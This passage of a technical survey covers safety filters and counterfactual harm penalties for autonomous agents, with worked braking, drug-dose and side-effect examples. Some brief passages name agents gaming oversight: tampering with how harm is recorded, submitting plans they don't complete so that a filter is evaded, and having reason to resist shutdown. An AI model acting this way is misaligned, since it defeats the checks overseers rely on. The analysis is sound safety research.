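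If the filter vetoes the action, it carries out the fallback policy's action instead. This moves the system one step along a recovery that was already available, and the remaining steps lead to rest. If the system is already at rest, the fallback policy keeps it there, so the claim remains true in either case.

Each decision therefore preserves the property, and the system never enters the failure set. The proof holds for any agent, including one that is untrained, defective or trying to cause a crash. Hsu and colleagues prove a more general version that also covers monitors without rollouts.

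The proof does rely on several assumptions about everything else:

- The fallback policy can recover from the starting state.
- The filter knows the current state.
- The world model predicts correctly, including what other people and machines will do.
- The failure set includes every outcome that the designer needs to prevent.
- The resting condition remains safe for as long as the system stays in it.
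- The test also covers the moments between decisions, finishes in time and controls hardware that obeys it.

In the braking example, a wrong prediction can cause a crash even when the filter applies its rule correctly. If the road is wet and allows braking at only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop, so full braking at the first decision would have been just enough to avoid the obstacle. But the filter's model assumes 5 m/s², so the filter lets the agent hold its speed, which uses up 10 m. With 40 m left, the car hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 40), or about 9 m/s.

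A resting condition can also stop being safe. *Policy Library CBF* describes simulations of a robot in a narrow hospital corridor, where approaching stretchers take up the full width. A stationary robot blocks their path, and it cannot keep retreating along the corridor because the stretchers are faster. The robot can stay safe only by entering a room and waiting for them to pass.

A filter can handle incomplete knowledge of the surroundings more easily if nothing there moves. Hsu and colleagues describe a robot that treats unexplored space as occupied. Its filter accepts an action only if the robot can still stop inside the area it has already found to be clear. Exploring can only enlarge that area, so it never invalidates a recovery that the filter has tested.

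According to Hess and colleagues, certifying a safe set may take as much effort as validating the main controller, depending on how complex the system is and how uncertain the model is.

### The perfect filter and its approximations

A filter can be safe and still be nearly useless. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids collisions by never moving. They therefore also describe the least restrictive filter possible.

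An action counts as safe if it keeps the next state inside the safe set under any disturbance within the assumed limits. Hsu and colleagues state that a *perfect filter* exists which leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces any other action with a safe one, so a system that starts in the safe set never fails. A replacement is always available because each state in the safe set has at least one action that keeps the system there.

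By the same proposition, the best result an agent can achieve through a perfect filter equals the best result of any policy that never fails. In principle, one team could therefore build the filter without knowing the task, and another could train the agent without teaching it about failures.

The difficulty is computing the safe set. A standard method gives each state a *safety value* V, the smallest margin to failure that the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

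V(x) = min [ g(x), max V(x′) ]

Here g(x) is the present margin, such as the distance to the obstacle, and x′ is the next state. The maximum is taken over the available actions. If disturbances are possible, the formula uses the worst one for each action. A state belongs to the safe set if V is zero or more. For the braking car, V is the remaining distance minus the stopping distance. V is 10 m at the start of the example and −5 m for the car that is 35 m away at 20 m/s.

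Engineers usually solve this equation on a grid that covers all states. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables produce a trillion states, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. A rollout test avoids this problem because it simulates only one possible future from the current state.

#### Learned safety values

A neural network can approximate the safety value for systems with many more variables. It scores an action quickly, without a rollout, but an error in the network can make a dangerous action look safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with rollouts on a simulated car with 40 or 72 observed quantities, depending on the task. In one task the car drove to a goal among pillars, and in the other it followed a circle inside a square wall. Both filters used the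 same learned fallback policy. One relied on a learned safety value, while the other simulated the fallback policy for up to 100 steps and checked whether the car came to a stop.

The rollout filter had no violations in either task over five training runs. The filter with the learned value had some, although fewer than either of two learning methods without a filter. It had these violations even though Oh and colleagues had tried several thresholds for it and kept the one with the best combination of reward and safety.

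The fallback policy came from a neural network in both cases. A rollout test can use an unreliable fallback policy because the test checks each recovery before relying on it. If the policy is poor, the filter rejects more actions but does not let the car crash. This depends on an accurate simulation, which is much easier to obtain when the car also drives in a simulator.

#### Gentler interventions

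Switching to the fallback policy at the last moment can be abrupt. Hess and colleagues simulate a car that approaches an obstacle at 6 m/s and never brakes unless the filter intervenes. The switching filter starts braking 3.6 m from the obstacle, at the full 5 m/s². Their alternative uses a *control barrier function*, which measures the safety margin, and limits how fast that margin can shrink. In their example, the limit is twice the margin's current size per second. This filter therefore starts braking 6.6 m from the obstacle and brakes less sharply.

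Kim and colleagues combine this with rollouts. Their method simulates the fallback policy to measure the margin, then looks for the action closest to the agent's proposal that does not reduce the margin too quickly. The fallback policy affects which actions are allowed but does not take control.

#### Vetoes of harmless actions

A rollout test may veto an action even if the agent would have stayed safe. Suppose the car is 40 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and the agent intends to change lanes a second later. The filter simulates half a second at constant speed followed by braking, predicts a crash and vetoes the action. Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup", because the filter tests the fallback maneuver instead of the agent's own plan.

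A method called *gatekeeper* reduces the problem by testing different moments for the fallback policy to take over. It might simulate the agent's policy for two seconds, until the car is in the clear lane, and then simulate the fallback policy braking there. If that rollout succeeds, the agent can continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the agent continue in every state where the basic test does, and possibly in others.

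Because gatekeeper simulates more of the agent's own behavior, it brings back the earlier problem of trusting the agent. It therefore suits a predictable but imperfect controller better than an agent that may misbehave.

### When the world model may be wrong

#### Worst-case sets

The filter failed on the wet road because its world model assumed a single value for braking deceleration. A more cautious model could allow for any value from 4 to 5 m/s². The filter then calculates a *forward-reachable set*, which contains every state the car could be in at each future moment. It accepts an action only if the whole set avoids the failure set and ends inside the resting condition. The induction proof still works because the real state is always in the predicted set.

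In the example, the filter must now assume a stopping distance of 50 m. It vetoes the first proposal to hold speed and brakes immediately, which prevents the crash on the wet road. On a dry road, it brakes 10 m earlier than necessary. The guarantee also holds only within the assumed range, so ice that limited braking to 3 m/s² would still cause a crash.

A filter that assumes the worst about other people can bring a machine to a standstill. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the exit ramp after failing to find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic. Some filters use traffic rules or past observations to narrow the range of expected behavior, but their safety guarantee then doesn't cover a driver who acts outside that range.

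#### Sampled futures

A filter can simulate a random sample of possible disturbances instead of covering them all. Hsu and colleagues describe a method by Bastani and Li that draws many sequences of disturbances, runs the fallback policy against each and derives a limit on the probability of failure. This gives the agent more freedom, because an extremely unlikely event no longer blocks every action.

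Random sampling can miss rare dangers. If one journey in a thousand involves black ice, there is about a 90% chance that 100 random samples will include none. Small risks also add up over many decisions. If each decision carries a risk of up to 0.1% and the system makes two decisions per second, adding the risks gives an upper bound of 100% after just over eight minutes, which guarantees nothing. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner, where an occasional failure may be acceptable, but much less so for self-driving cars.

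#### A simulated adversary

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find dangerous disturbances, so another approach trains a neural network to produce them. In Hsu and colleagues' method, one network learns to keep the system safe while another learns to make it fail, for example by choosing the most damaging gusts of wind or errors in the model. After training against the second network, the first becomes the fallback policy.

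The adversary may still miss the most dangerous disturbance, so surviving its attacks does not prove the system is safe. Hsu and colleagues combine the trained fallback policy with a worst-case rollout during operation to get a firm guarantee. The resulting filter is somewhat more restrictive than the trained policy would require.

Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using a simulated human as the adversary for AI systems that interact with people. A language model could supply a range of possible responses, and the adversary would choose the most harmful. The designer has to decide which responses to include, because if the simulated human may do anything, almost any advice could end badly. They suggest that a designer might exclude cases in which people knowingly harm themselves, but the guarantee would then not cover those cases.

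#### Several fallback policies

*Policy Library CBF* tested its library of maneuvers on a simulated highway where one or two obstacles stood on a patch of black ice. The car traveled at 10 m/s, and friction on the patch was a quarter of normal. The filters had no information about the ice until the car reached it. Over 100 trials, filters whose only fallback policy was braking failed in 62 to 78% of cases. Filters whose only fallback policy was a lane change in one fixed direction failed in 14 to 82% of cases, depending on the filter and the direction.

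The library contained four policies, which were braking, a lane change in each direction, and the car's normal controller. The filter that used it had no failures and took about 6 milliseconds per decision. An existing filter with the same policies also had no failures, but took about half a second per decision.

The failure rate also depended on how the filter chose among the available policies. It normally selected the one that left the car the widest range of actions. When the researchers made it select the policy that required the smallest immediate correction, the failure rate rose from 0% to 34%. A small correction can keep the car on its original course until it has no good way to escape.

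These results have a weaker guarantee than the induction proof. The library accepts policies that avoid failure up to the horizon, which was 3 seconds in the highway test, even if they do not end in a resting condition. This makes it much easier to add a new maneuver while driving, but a rollout that looks safe for 3 seconds may still lead to a state where failure is unavoidable. The lasting guarantee applies only if all policies in the library have proven resting conditions, the filter's constraints meet further mathematical requirements, and the surroundings do not change.

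#### Weighing several theories

All these methods start from a fixed idea of what could happen. A filter can instead keep several theories of the world and update their probabilities as observations come in. The updated probabilities are called the *posterior*. To find a theory that is both plausible and cautious, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and selects the theory with the highest product. The filter then uses the probability of harm under that theory.

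Suppose a filter assigns a 95% probability to the road being dry and 5% to it being icy. Holding speed has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash on a dry road and a 90% chance on ice. Multiplying each theory's probability by its crash risk gives 0.00095 for the dry road and 0.045 for ice, so the filter uses the icy theory and treats the risk as 90%. Averaging over both theories would give a risk of about 4.6%, which would pass a 5% limit.

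Bengio and colleagues prove that the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm if there are enough observations and the true theory is among those the filter considers. A filter that had never been given a theory of ice could not become cautious about ice in this way. An agent may also encounter its most dangerous situation before there are enough observations to rule out the wrong theories.

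An agent might also tamper with the definition of harm. If harm is recorded correctly in all but a few unusual situations, the agent could try to bring about one of those situations, where harm occurs but goes unrecorded. The fault is in how the filter recognizes a failure, so better predictions of the physical world would not fix it.

### What filtering does to learning

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not limit what a reinforcement learning agent can learn in the long run, though researchers have often assumed that strict filters do. The theorem requires that a perfect filter exists, that every training episode starts in the safe set, and that rewards are bounded. It also requires that the filter, the rewards and the rules of the environment do not change over time.

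Under these conditions, the system never leaves the safe set during training, whichever learning algorithm the designer uses. An algorithm known to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place, provided it still explores enough. Once the agent's policy is within some margin of the best possible with the filter, the agent and filter together perform within the same margin of the best policy that never fails.

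The proof treats the filter as part of the agent's environment. A perfect filter ensures that only safe actions are executed, and it leaves every safe action unchanged. The agent therefore has the same effective choices as a policy that must obey the safety rule, so the highest achievable reward is the same.

If a dangerous shortcut earns more reward than any safe route, even a perfect filter reduces the agent's reward by the difference. An imperfect filter can reduce it further. For example, if its only fallback policy is braking, it may block every approach to a lane change, so the agent never practices what might be the best safe maneuver.

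The guarantee applies to the agent and filter together. When a filter replaces a reckless action with an excellent safe one, the agent has no reason to stop proposing the reckless action. Such an agent could earn the highest possible reward with the filter and crash as soon as someone removed it.

In the simulated car experiments, agents trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained without one. On the circular course, the agent with the rollout filter also learned faster and earned the most reward. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter prevented many unproductive attempts, since driving faster around the circle made hitting the wall more likely. Their filters were imperfect, so the results suggest the benefit may extend somewhat beyond the theorem's conditions.

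An agent trained without the filter may behave worse when someone adds it later. If the agent keeps proposing an action that the filter vetoes, the system alternates between that action and the fallback policy, which engineers call *chattering*. For example, the cautious filter allows for brakes as weak as 4 m/s², but on a dry road they achieve 5 m/s². If the agent always proposes to hold its speed, the filter brakes for 2 seconds, which slows the car to 10 m/s and leaves more room than the filter requires. It then accepts the agent's proposal for half a second, brakes for another second and accepts the proposal again. The car remains safe, but the ride is unpleasant and the brakes wear faster.

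Leaving the fallback policy in control for longer reduces the switching, but Hess and colleagues note that the main controller then has less influence. Training with the filter in place can teach the agent what its proposals lead to. Hsu and colleagues also describe work that added the safety value to the agent's reward, which taught the agent to stay away from the boundary and trigger fewer interventions.

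## Measuring harm against what a default policy would have caused

A veto is of little use once failure is unavoidable. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 35 m from an obstacle, will crash even if it brakes at its full 5 m/s². Every action therefore fails the test, although some lead to a much worse crash than others.

A third construction compares two futures, as a penalty does, but counts only how much worse off someone ends up than under a *default policy*, a fixed policy used as the baseline. If the default policy is full braking, the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. If the agent waits half a second before braking, the car hits it at about 12 m/s. The harm counted against the agent is the extra 5 m/s, not the 7 m/s that nobody could have prevented.

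### Fresh chance events or the same ones

The comparison is fair only if both futures take place in the same circumstances, with the same ice on the road and the same pedestrians. This requires a stricter kind of counterfactual than the ones described so far. In most penalties, the counterfactual future is a fresh simulation from the current state, with its own chance events, so the filter can compare only averages. The stricter kind replays what happened with the same chance events. The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides such a replay into three steps:

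1. *Abduction*: infer from the outcome which chance events occurred.
2. *Action*: replace the agent's action with the default one.
3. *Prediction*: run the model again with those chance events held fixed.

Suppose two patients have the same disease. Without treatment, Ann would recover and Ben would die. Drug A affects neither of them, while drug B kills Ann and cures Ben. Both drugs have the same survival rate, one patient out of two. A replay for each patient shows that only drug B kills someone who would have lived without treatment.

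*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a larger example, in which a disease kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, yet doctors prefer treatment 1.

Their model gives each patient three independent traits. Half of the patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient who dies after treatment 1 must have been resistant and not robust, so the patient also dies in the replay without treatment. A patient who dies after treatment 2 must have been allergic but may have been robust, so there is a 50% chance that the patient would have lived untreated. Treatment 2 therefore harms 10% of patients, and treatment 1 harms none.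 If the replay drew new chance events instead, every patient who died would have a 50% chance of surviving in it, and both treatments would appear to harm 10%.

A filter that judges an action before it is taken has no outcome to infer anything from. Instead, it can sample a set of possible chance events, simulate both the proposed action and the default under those same events, and record how much worse the action turns out, if at all. It repeats this for many sets of events.

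### The definition and the penalty

Richens and colleagues define the expected harm of an action a as

harm(a) = average over chance events e of max(0, U(default, e) − U(a, e))

where U is the person's *utility*, a number for how well off that person is. Once the outcome is known, the average covers only chance events consistent with it. *Benefit* is the same formula with the two utilities exchanged.

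Benefit minus harm always equals the difference in average utility between the action and the default. For example, treatment 1 benefits 30% of patients and harms none, while treatment 2 benefits 40% and harms 10%. Both improve on the default by 30 percentage points, so an agent that maximizes average utility has no reason to prefer either. Richens and colleagues break the tie by subtracting β · harm from the utility. Both treatments have an average utility of 0.8, so with β = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

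This differs from ordinary risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has made an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does, or cancel the investment and return $80. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a multiple of the variance, never chooses the $10 trade. As its risk aversion grows, it switches directly from a larger stake to cancelling, because it penalizes market swings even when they would have happened anyway. The harm penalty compares each option with leaving the investment alone in the same market, so the $10 trade causes no harm.

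However, a harm penalty does not guarantee caution. If β is below about 12, the assistant multiplies the stake by 20, because doing so raises the average return by $1,900 while the expected harm is about $158. The larger stake could turn a loss of $100 into one of $2,000.

#### An application to drug doses

Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model from a meta-analysis of randomized trials. The default was a dose of zero, and utility was the improvement in symptoms. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg per day. With β = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose could remove 90% of the expected harm while reducing the average effect by 2%, or remove half of the harm while reducing the effect by 0.2%.

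These large relative reductions start from a small amount of harm. With the published parameters, the formula gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. Roughly 4 patients in 1,000 would do worse with the drug than without it. This is why even a weight of 100 changes the dose by only 2 mg.

### Why outcome statistics are not enough

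Richens and colleagues prove that no change to the scoring, such as giving deaths after treatment 2 a lower score, can replace replays in every case. Their theorem covers *factual* objectives, which depend only on the situation, the action and the outcome. These include expected reward, aversion to risk, and scores learned from human feedback.

An action is *strictly harmful* if some other action has at least as high an average utility and a lower expected harm. According to the theorem, every factual objective can favor a strictly harmful action after some change in how outcomes arise, even if the agent retrains after the change. The theorem assumes that there are a default action and at least two others, and that the best outcome of each action is better than the worst outcome of any other.

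The proof compares worlds that produce identical statistics. Suppose only robust patients are allergic to treatment 2. The treatment saves 80% of patients, but everyone it kills would otherwise have lived, so it harms 20%. If only patients who are not robust have the allergy, the survival rate is again 80% but the harm is zero. A third treatment that saves 80% and harms 10% would be better than treatment 2 in the first world but worse in the second. A factual objective gives the treatments the same scores in both worlds, so it must allow the wrong choice in at least one.

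The harm penalty can never favor a strictly harmful action, because the less harmful alternative would score higher. But this advantage depends on knowing which world the agent is in. The theorem also shows only that a damaging change exists, not how likely one is.

### Training vehicles to cause no additional harm

*Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) uses this idea to solve a practical problem in reinforcement learning. A common method raises the penalty weight on safety violations during training until the agent stops committing them. If some violations are unavoidable, the weight keeps rising and learning becomes unstable. Designers can avoid this by starting every training run in an easy, safe state, but the agent then gets little practice near the boundary of the safe set and may behave badly there.

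Their constraint requires the following quantity to be zero on average:

harm = max(0, agent's worst violation − max(0, default policy's worst violation))

A violation is positive when the system has failed and negative when it has a safety margin. With the inner maximum, the agent does not have to keep a wider margin than necessary just because the default policy would have. The default policy meets the constraint from any state, since it causes no more damage than itself. The constraint is therefore always achievable, and training can begin even in states where a crash is certain.

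Vaskov and colleagues also tested a weaker constraint that compares averages. It would let an agent crash on a dry road where braking would have worked, provided the agent also avoided a crash by swerving on an icy road where braking would have failed. The harm constraint compares the policies on each road separately, so avoiding one crash cannot offset causing another.

In the first of two simulations, a rover drove through a U-shaped corridor with unpredictable friction. Its default policy braked as hard as possible and steered toward the center, but could not keep the rover safe from half of the starting states. In the second, a truck had to park a trailer whose wheelbase it could not observe. Its default policy braked while holding the wheels at their current angle, and could not keep the truck safe from 22% of the starting states. Violations in the truck task counted for more at higher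 speeds, to reflect the energy of a collision.

The simulator recorded all chance events so the replay could reuse them exactly. It ran for five steps in the rover task and four in the truck task, and a neural network then estimated what would follow. Vaskov and colleagues tested each trained agent from 20,000 random starting states. In the table, "stayed safe" covers only the starts from which the default policy would have stayed safe.

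| Training constraint | Rover stayed safe | Rover caused harm | Truck stayed safe | Truck caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | 96% | 5% | 94% | 11% |
| Probability of harm | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |
| Average difference in severity | 97% | 5% | 92% | 14% |
| Probability of any violation, easy starts only | 96% | 5% | 94% | 16% |
| Direct Behavior Specification, an earlier method | 96% | 6% | 93% | 18% |

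Agents with a harm constraint caused the least harm in both tasks, but a different version of the constraint did best in each. Vaskov and colleagues suggest that the probability version did worse with the truck because only full braking brings the harm to zero, and an agent that picks its actions with some randomness rarely brakes exactly that hard. In several comparisons, the harm constraints beat the other methods by only a few percentage points, and neither version brought harm down to the required zero.

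The crude default policies did not limit the agents much. In 9% of the truck tests, the agent trained on severity of harm stayed safe where the default policy would have crashed. The extra simulation lengthened training by 5% for the rover and 25% for the truck.

### Choosing the default

By this definition, the default action never causes harm, because the two futures are identical. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who never treats anyone causes no harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (*Quantifying Harm*, 2022) consider this a serious flaw. If treatment 2 is the only one available, it scores 0.8 − 0.1β and no treatment scores 0.5, so with β above 3 the agent would let half of its patients die rather than use a treatment that saves 80%.

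*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) describes a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor has done no harm by this measure, which seems wrong.

Richens and colleagues reply in the appendices to *Counterfactual harm* that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be harmless or morally right. Comparing the drug with no drug shows whether the drug itself did harm. If a doctor has a duty to give treatment 1 and neglects it, the right default is treatment 1, and the neglect harms 30% of patients. For a passer-by with no such duty, the default is to do nothing.

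The reply is logically sound, but it means that whoever picks the default can often determine the verdict. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which prices the side effects of AI agents' actions, addresses this with a contract that fixes a safe default for each intended action in advance, so the operator cannot pick a more favorable one after seeing the price.

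Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a *default utility*, the level of well-being that a person could reasonably expect. An action does harm if it causes an outcome below that level when another action could have led to a better one. Failing to tip a waiter is therefore harmful in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in countries where they don't. The designer must still choose the default, which Beckers and colleagues regard as an advantage because it makes the real disagreement explicit.

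Their method also considers all the alternatives together. If patients can expect a cure, treatment 1 harms the 16% who die but would have survived with treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms the 20% it kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway, because it directly causes their deaths. Richens and colleagues object that in medicine, treatment 1 would normally be described as less effective for those 16%, not harmful, since none of them would have done better untreated. Vaskov and colleagues find a default policy more natural for machines that move, because a default utility would have to come from an analysis of what the machine can do.

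### Damage that would have happened anyway

Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp after failing to tell it apart from a nearby rebel camp. The rebels were about to kill all the refugees. If the default is to hold fire, the refugees die either way, so the drone does no harm under the simple definition. Philosophers call this *preemption*, because one cause acts before another can produce the same result.

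Beckers and colleagues solve the problem with a theory of causation that can hold some actual facts fixed during the comparison. One such fact is that the rebels did not kill the refugees, because the bomb killed them first. If that stays fixed, the refugees survive when the drone holds fire, so the bombing harmed them.

Richens and colleagues handle such cases by leaving some chains of cause and effect out of the calculation, such as those that run through other people's reactions. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeler could choose which chains to leave out to get the answer they want. Richens and colleagues respond with two cases that have the same causal structure. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob and thereby prevents another thief from taking $2. In the other, a distant shooter gives a captive a painless death before a torturer can begin. Most people would say that the thief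 harmed Bob, but many would deny that the shooter harmed the captive. Richens and colleagues conclude that no single formula can match both judgments.

They also argue that holding facts fixed can lead to blaming the wrong person. In their example, a soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to attempt a rescue. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted the rescue, a second sharpshooter would have shot the soldier dead instead. If we hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier even though the soldier would have died either way.

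A filter that uses the simple definition lets an agent do any damage that someone else would otherwise have done. Counting only direct effects removes this loophole but can penalize an agent for preventing something worse. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. The car helped him compared with doing nothing, but it harmed him if only the direct effect of hitting the fence counts. The driver also complains that the car should have alerted him so that he could swerve around the obstacle. Whether he is right depends on his driving skill and on whether an alert counts as one of the car's options.

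### A model of what nobody can observe

No experiment can show what would have happened to the same patient both with and without treatment. Trials measure the survival rate in each group, but not how many treated patients died who would have lived without treatment, and harm depends on that number. A simulator has the same problem. Vaskov and colleagues note that one can always rewrite a random simulator as fixed rules plus chance events. But there may be several ways to do this that give the same probabilities and different amounts of harm.

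When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the largest amount of harm consistent with the data. The share of patients harmed cannot exceed the share who die when treated or the share who survive untreated. A penalty based on this limit still prevents the agent from accepting too much harm for a given benefit. However, the limit is 20% for both treatments in their example, so the penalty cannot distinguish the harmless treatment from the harmful one.

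A filter might instead rely on the agent's own model to measure harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm as the loss that an AI's internal model predicts relative to a baseline decision. If that model is wrong, an action it predicts to be harmless can still hurt someone.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) assumes a correlation between each person's outcomes under the two actions, then recommends repeating the analysis with other values. The assumed value can greatly change the estimated harm. Suppose the average outcome is 6 under a treatment and 5 under the default, both with a standard deviation of 2. Under the paper's formula, the treatment harms 36% of patients if the correlation is 0, 13% if it is 0.9 and nobody if it is 1, though the data would look the same in all three cases.

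The test used records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with one of four drug combinations as the default. A policy trained only for good outcomes scored 6.06 and had an estimated harm rate of 26.8%. Policies trained with a harm penalty had harm rates between 6.5% and 13.0%, depending on the penalty weight and the assumed correlation, and their outcome scores were 6 to 19% lower. The harm formula depends on the correlation, but the estimate for the policy without a penalty was 26.8% at every correlation, so the results do not show how much the measured harm depends on that assumption. The method counts only harm to the immediate outcome of each decision, so it would miss a treatment that helps this month and does damage later.

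## Thought experiments and arguments about what the comparison misses

A badly chosen default can excuse real harm, and the fixed policies behind penalties and vetoes can mislead a filter in similar ways. Critics, often the filters' own designers, have invented small cases in which the simulation leads to the wrong verdict. These cases can't show how often a filter would fail in practice, but most are simple enough to check against the formulas, and several apply more narrowly than they first seem to.

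### When doing nothing means a crash

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a problem with their own stepwise baseline. An agent drives a car along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, the simulated futures with and without the spill both end in a wreck, so Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the agent would receive no penalty for the spill.

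The formula for the rollout value still gives the coffee spill a small penalty. Suppose the value is 1 while the seats are clean and 0 after a spill or a crash, and the crash comes at step 3 of the rollout. The future without the spill is then worth 1 − γ³, and the future with it is worth 0. The difference is 0.27 with γ = 0.9 and 0.03 with γ = 0.99, whereas it would be 1 without the crash. A designer who raises γ to catch slow damage, such as a vase on a long conveyor belt, therefore also reduces the penalty for the spill.

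Starting the comparison at the beginning of the task may not help because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

One reply is that the baseline was never supposed to be safe. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) write that it represents what happens by default, and that bad outcomes of the default don't count as side effects because the agent did not cause them. This is convincing for a vase that was already about to fall. It is less convincing for a driver, because the car crashes only in a simulation that removes the driver, while the real car stays on the road with coffee on its seats.

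Following the road would be a better baseline for the car, as the 2018 paper suggests, but such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts write a safe policy for each application. They warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible, and they think designers must solve the problem before using penalties for tasks that need continuous control.

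The same mistake has the opposite effect on a veto. If the fallback policy is to let go of the wheel, every rollout on the winding road ends in a crash, so the filter rejects every action, including careful steering. The crash largely cancels out in a penalty because it appears in both of the futures being compared, but it counts in full in a veto, which simulates only one future.

A poor fallback policy reduces performance but not safety. If it brakes at only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s instead of 40 m, so the filter intervenes much earlier than necessary. A fallback policy that lets go of the wheel is worse, because the filter would let go of the wheel whenever it rejected an action. The safety proof doesn't cover that case, since it assumes that the fallback can recover from the starting state.

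### Actions that only make sense together

The simulated agent takes one action and then stops, so the filter may judge only part of a sensible plan. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline and no-op rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the simulated agent never closes it. One step later, the door is open in both simulated futures, so the vase breaks in the baseline too.

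Suppose the agent earns 20 points for the shopping, receives a penalty of 8 for opening the door, and loses 1 point for the time it takes to close it again. It ends up with 12 points if it leaves the door open and 11 if it closes it. Closing the door would save the vase but would not remove the penalty, so the agent has no reason to do it.

Comparing with inaction from the start of the task solves this, because in that scenario the agent never leaves the house and the vase stays whole. It also brings back unwanted offsetting, where the agent undoes its own work. Krakovna and colleagues would prevent this by rewarding every state in which the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the offsetting might also make the agent ignore the side effects of the completed state. Many tasks never reach a completed state. An agent that keeps earning reward after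 it has finished also has a reason to resist being switched off.

One proposed alternative is a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. If the goal is to reach the shop, opening the door comes before the goal, so the agent may reverse it. If the goal is to take a vase off a conveyor belt, the vase's survival comes after the goal, so the agent must not undo it. The graph gives the right answer in both examples, but someone has to supply it, and the proposal covers only tasks with a definite goal state.

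Naiff and Goel discuss another compromise, in which the filter judges a plan for several steps at once and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. Under this comparison, a plan that includes closing the door causes no damage to the vase. The agent may still undo some of its work within that period, but they consider this less serious than undoing changes from long ago, because people may have based decisions on those older changes. The filter would also have to hold the agent to its plan. Otherwise the agent could submit a plan that includes closing the door, carry it out only as far as opening the door, and then submit a new plan whose baseline already includes the broken vase.

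The same problem arises when the simulation doesn't let a jumping agent prepare for its landing, because the penalty then includes an injury the agent would have avoided. Whether this is a mistake depends on what could interrupt the agent. If people may need to switch it off in midair, the rollout accurately forecasts what would follow. For this reason, a veto allows a jump only if the fallback policy can land it.

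### Surroundings in which everything matters

In some circumstances, a trivial action changes a great deal. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice instead of Bob, partly because he ate apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They argue that the breakfast should still count as low impact, because many minor events could have swung such an election.

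An agent that moves around eventually changes the weather, and a penalty that compares single futures would count that as a large change. Lindner and colleagues argue that the agent will then either do nothing or act with too little restraint. Suppose that moving around has a measured deviation of 0.90, and that moving around and breaking a vase has a deviation of 0.92. If the work earns 5 points, the agent stops working when the penalty's weight, β, is above about 5.6. At any lower weight, breaking the vase adds at most 0.11 points to the penalty, so almost any shortcut that breaks it is worth taking.

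Better prediction makes the problem worse, since an agent with a crude world model would not foresee its effects on the weather. The problem is also worse if moving has chaotic effects than if only firing a weapon does, because the agent can usually do its job without firing but not without moving.

#### Averages instead of single futures

Armstrong and Levinstein respond by comparing probabilities. If Alice wins half of the simulated elections whatever the voter eats, breakfast has no measured effect on the result, even if changing it often changes the winner when the simulated chance events are held fixed. Lindner and colleagues consider this approach promising, though in 2021 they knew of no penalty that used it.

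Averages also fail when a person has a 10% chance of walking in and knocking over a vase. An agent could stop the person every time and break the vase itself 10% of the time, leaving the average unchanged. Comparing simulations with matched chance events would expose this, but it would also count the breakfast as a large effect. To get both cases right, a designer needs another way to decide which differences between individual futures matter.

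Averaging also removes the penalty only for effects the agent can't predict. If the AI knows the voter well enough to foresee what apricots will do, the probabilities in its model differ and the penalty returns. That seems right when the AI is deliberately choosing the winner, and Armstrong and Levinstein see it as an advantage that limited foresight helps separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. But an AI with perfect foresight would always know which candidate its choice of breakfast would elect.

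#### Coarser features

The other remedy is to describe the world less finely. Armstrong and Levinstein write that it matters little if the atoms of the US president are slightly to the left of where they would have been, so their penalty tracks large-scale variables such as air pressure in a city. Lindner and colleagues reply that chaos can affect coarse variables too, as it does with the weather. An advanced AI might also revise its description of the world to make better predictions, and the designer would then no longer control how coarse that description is.

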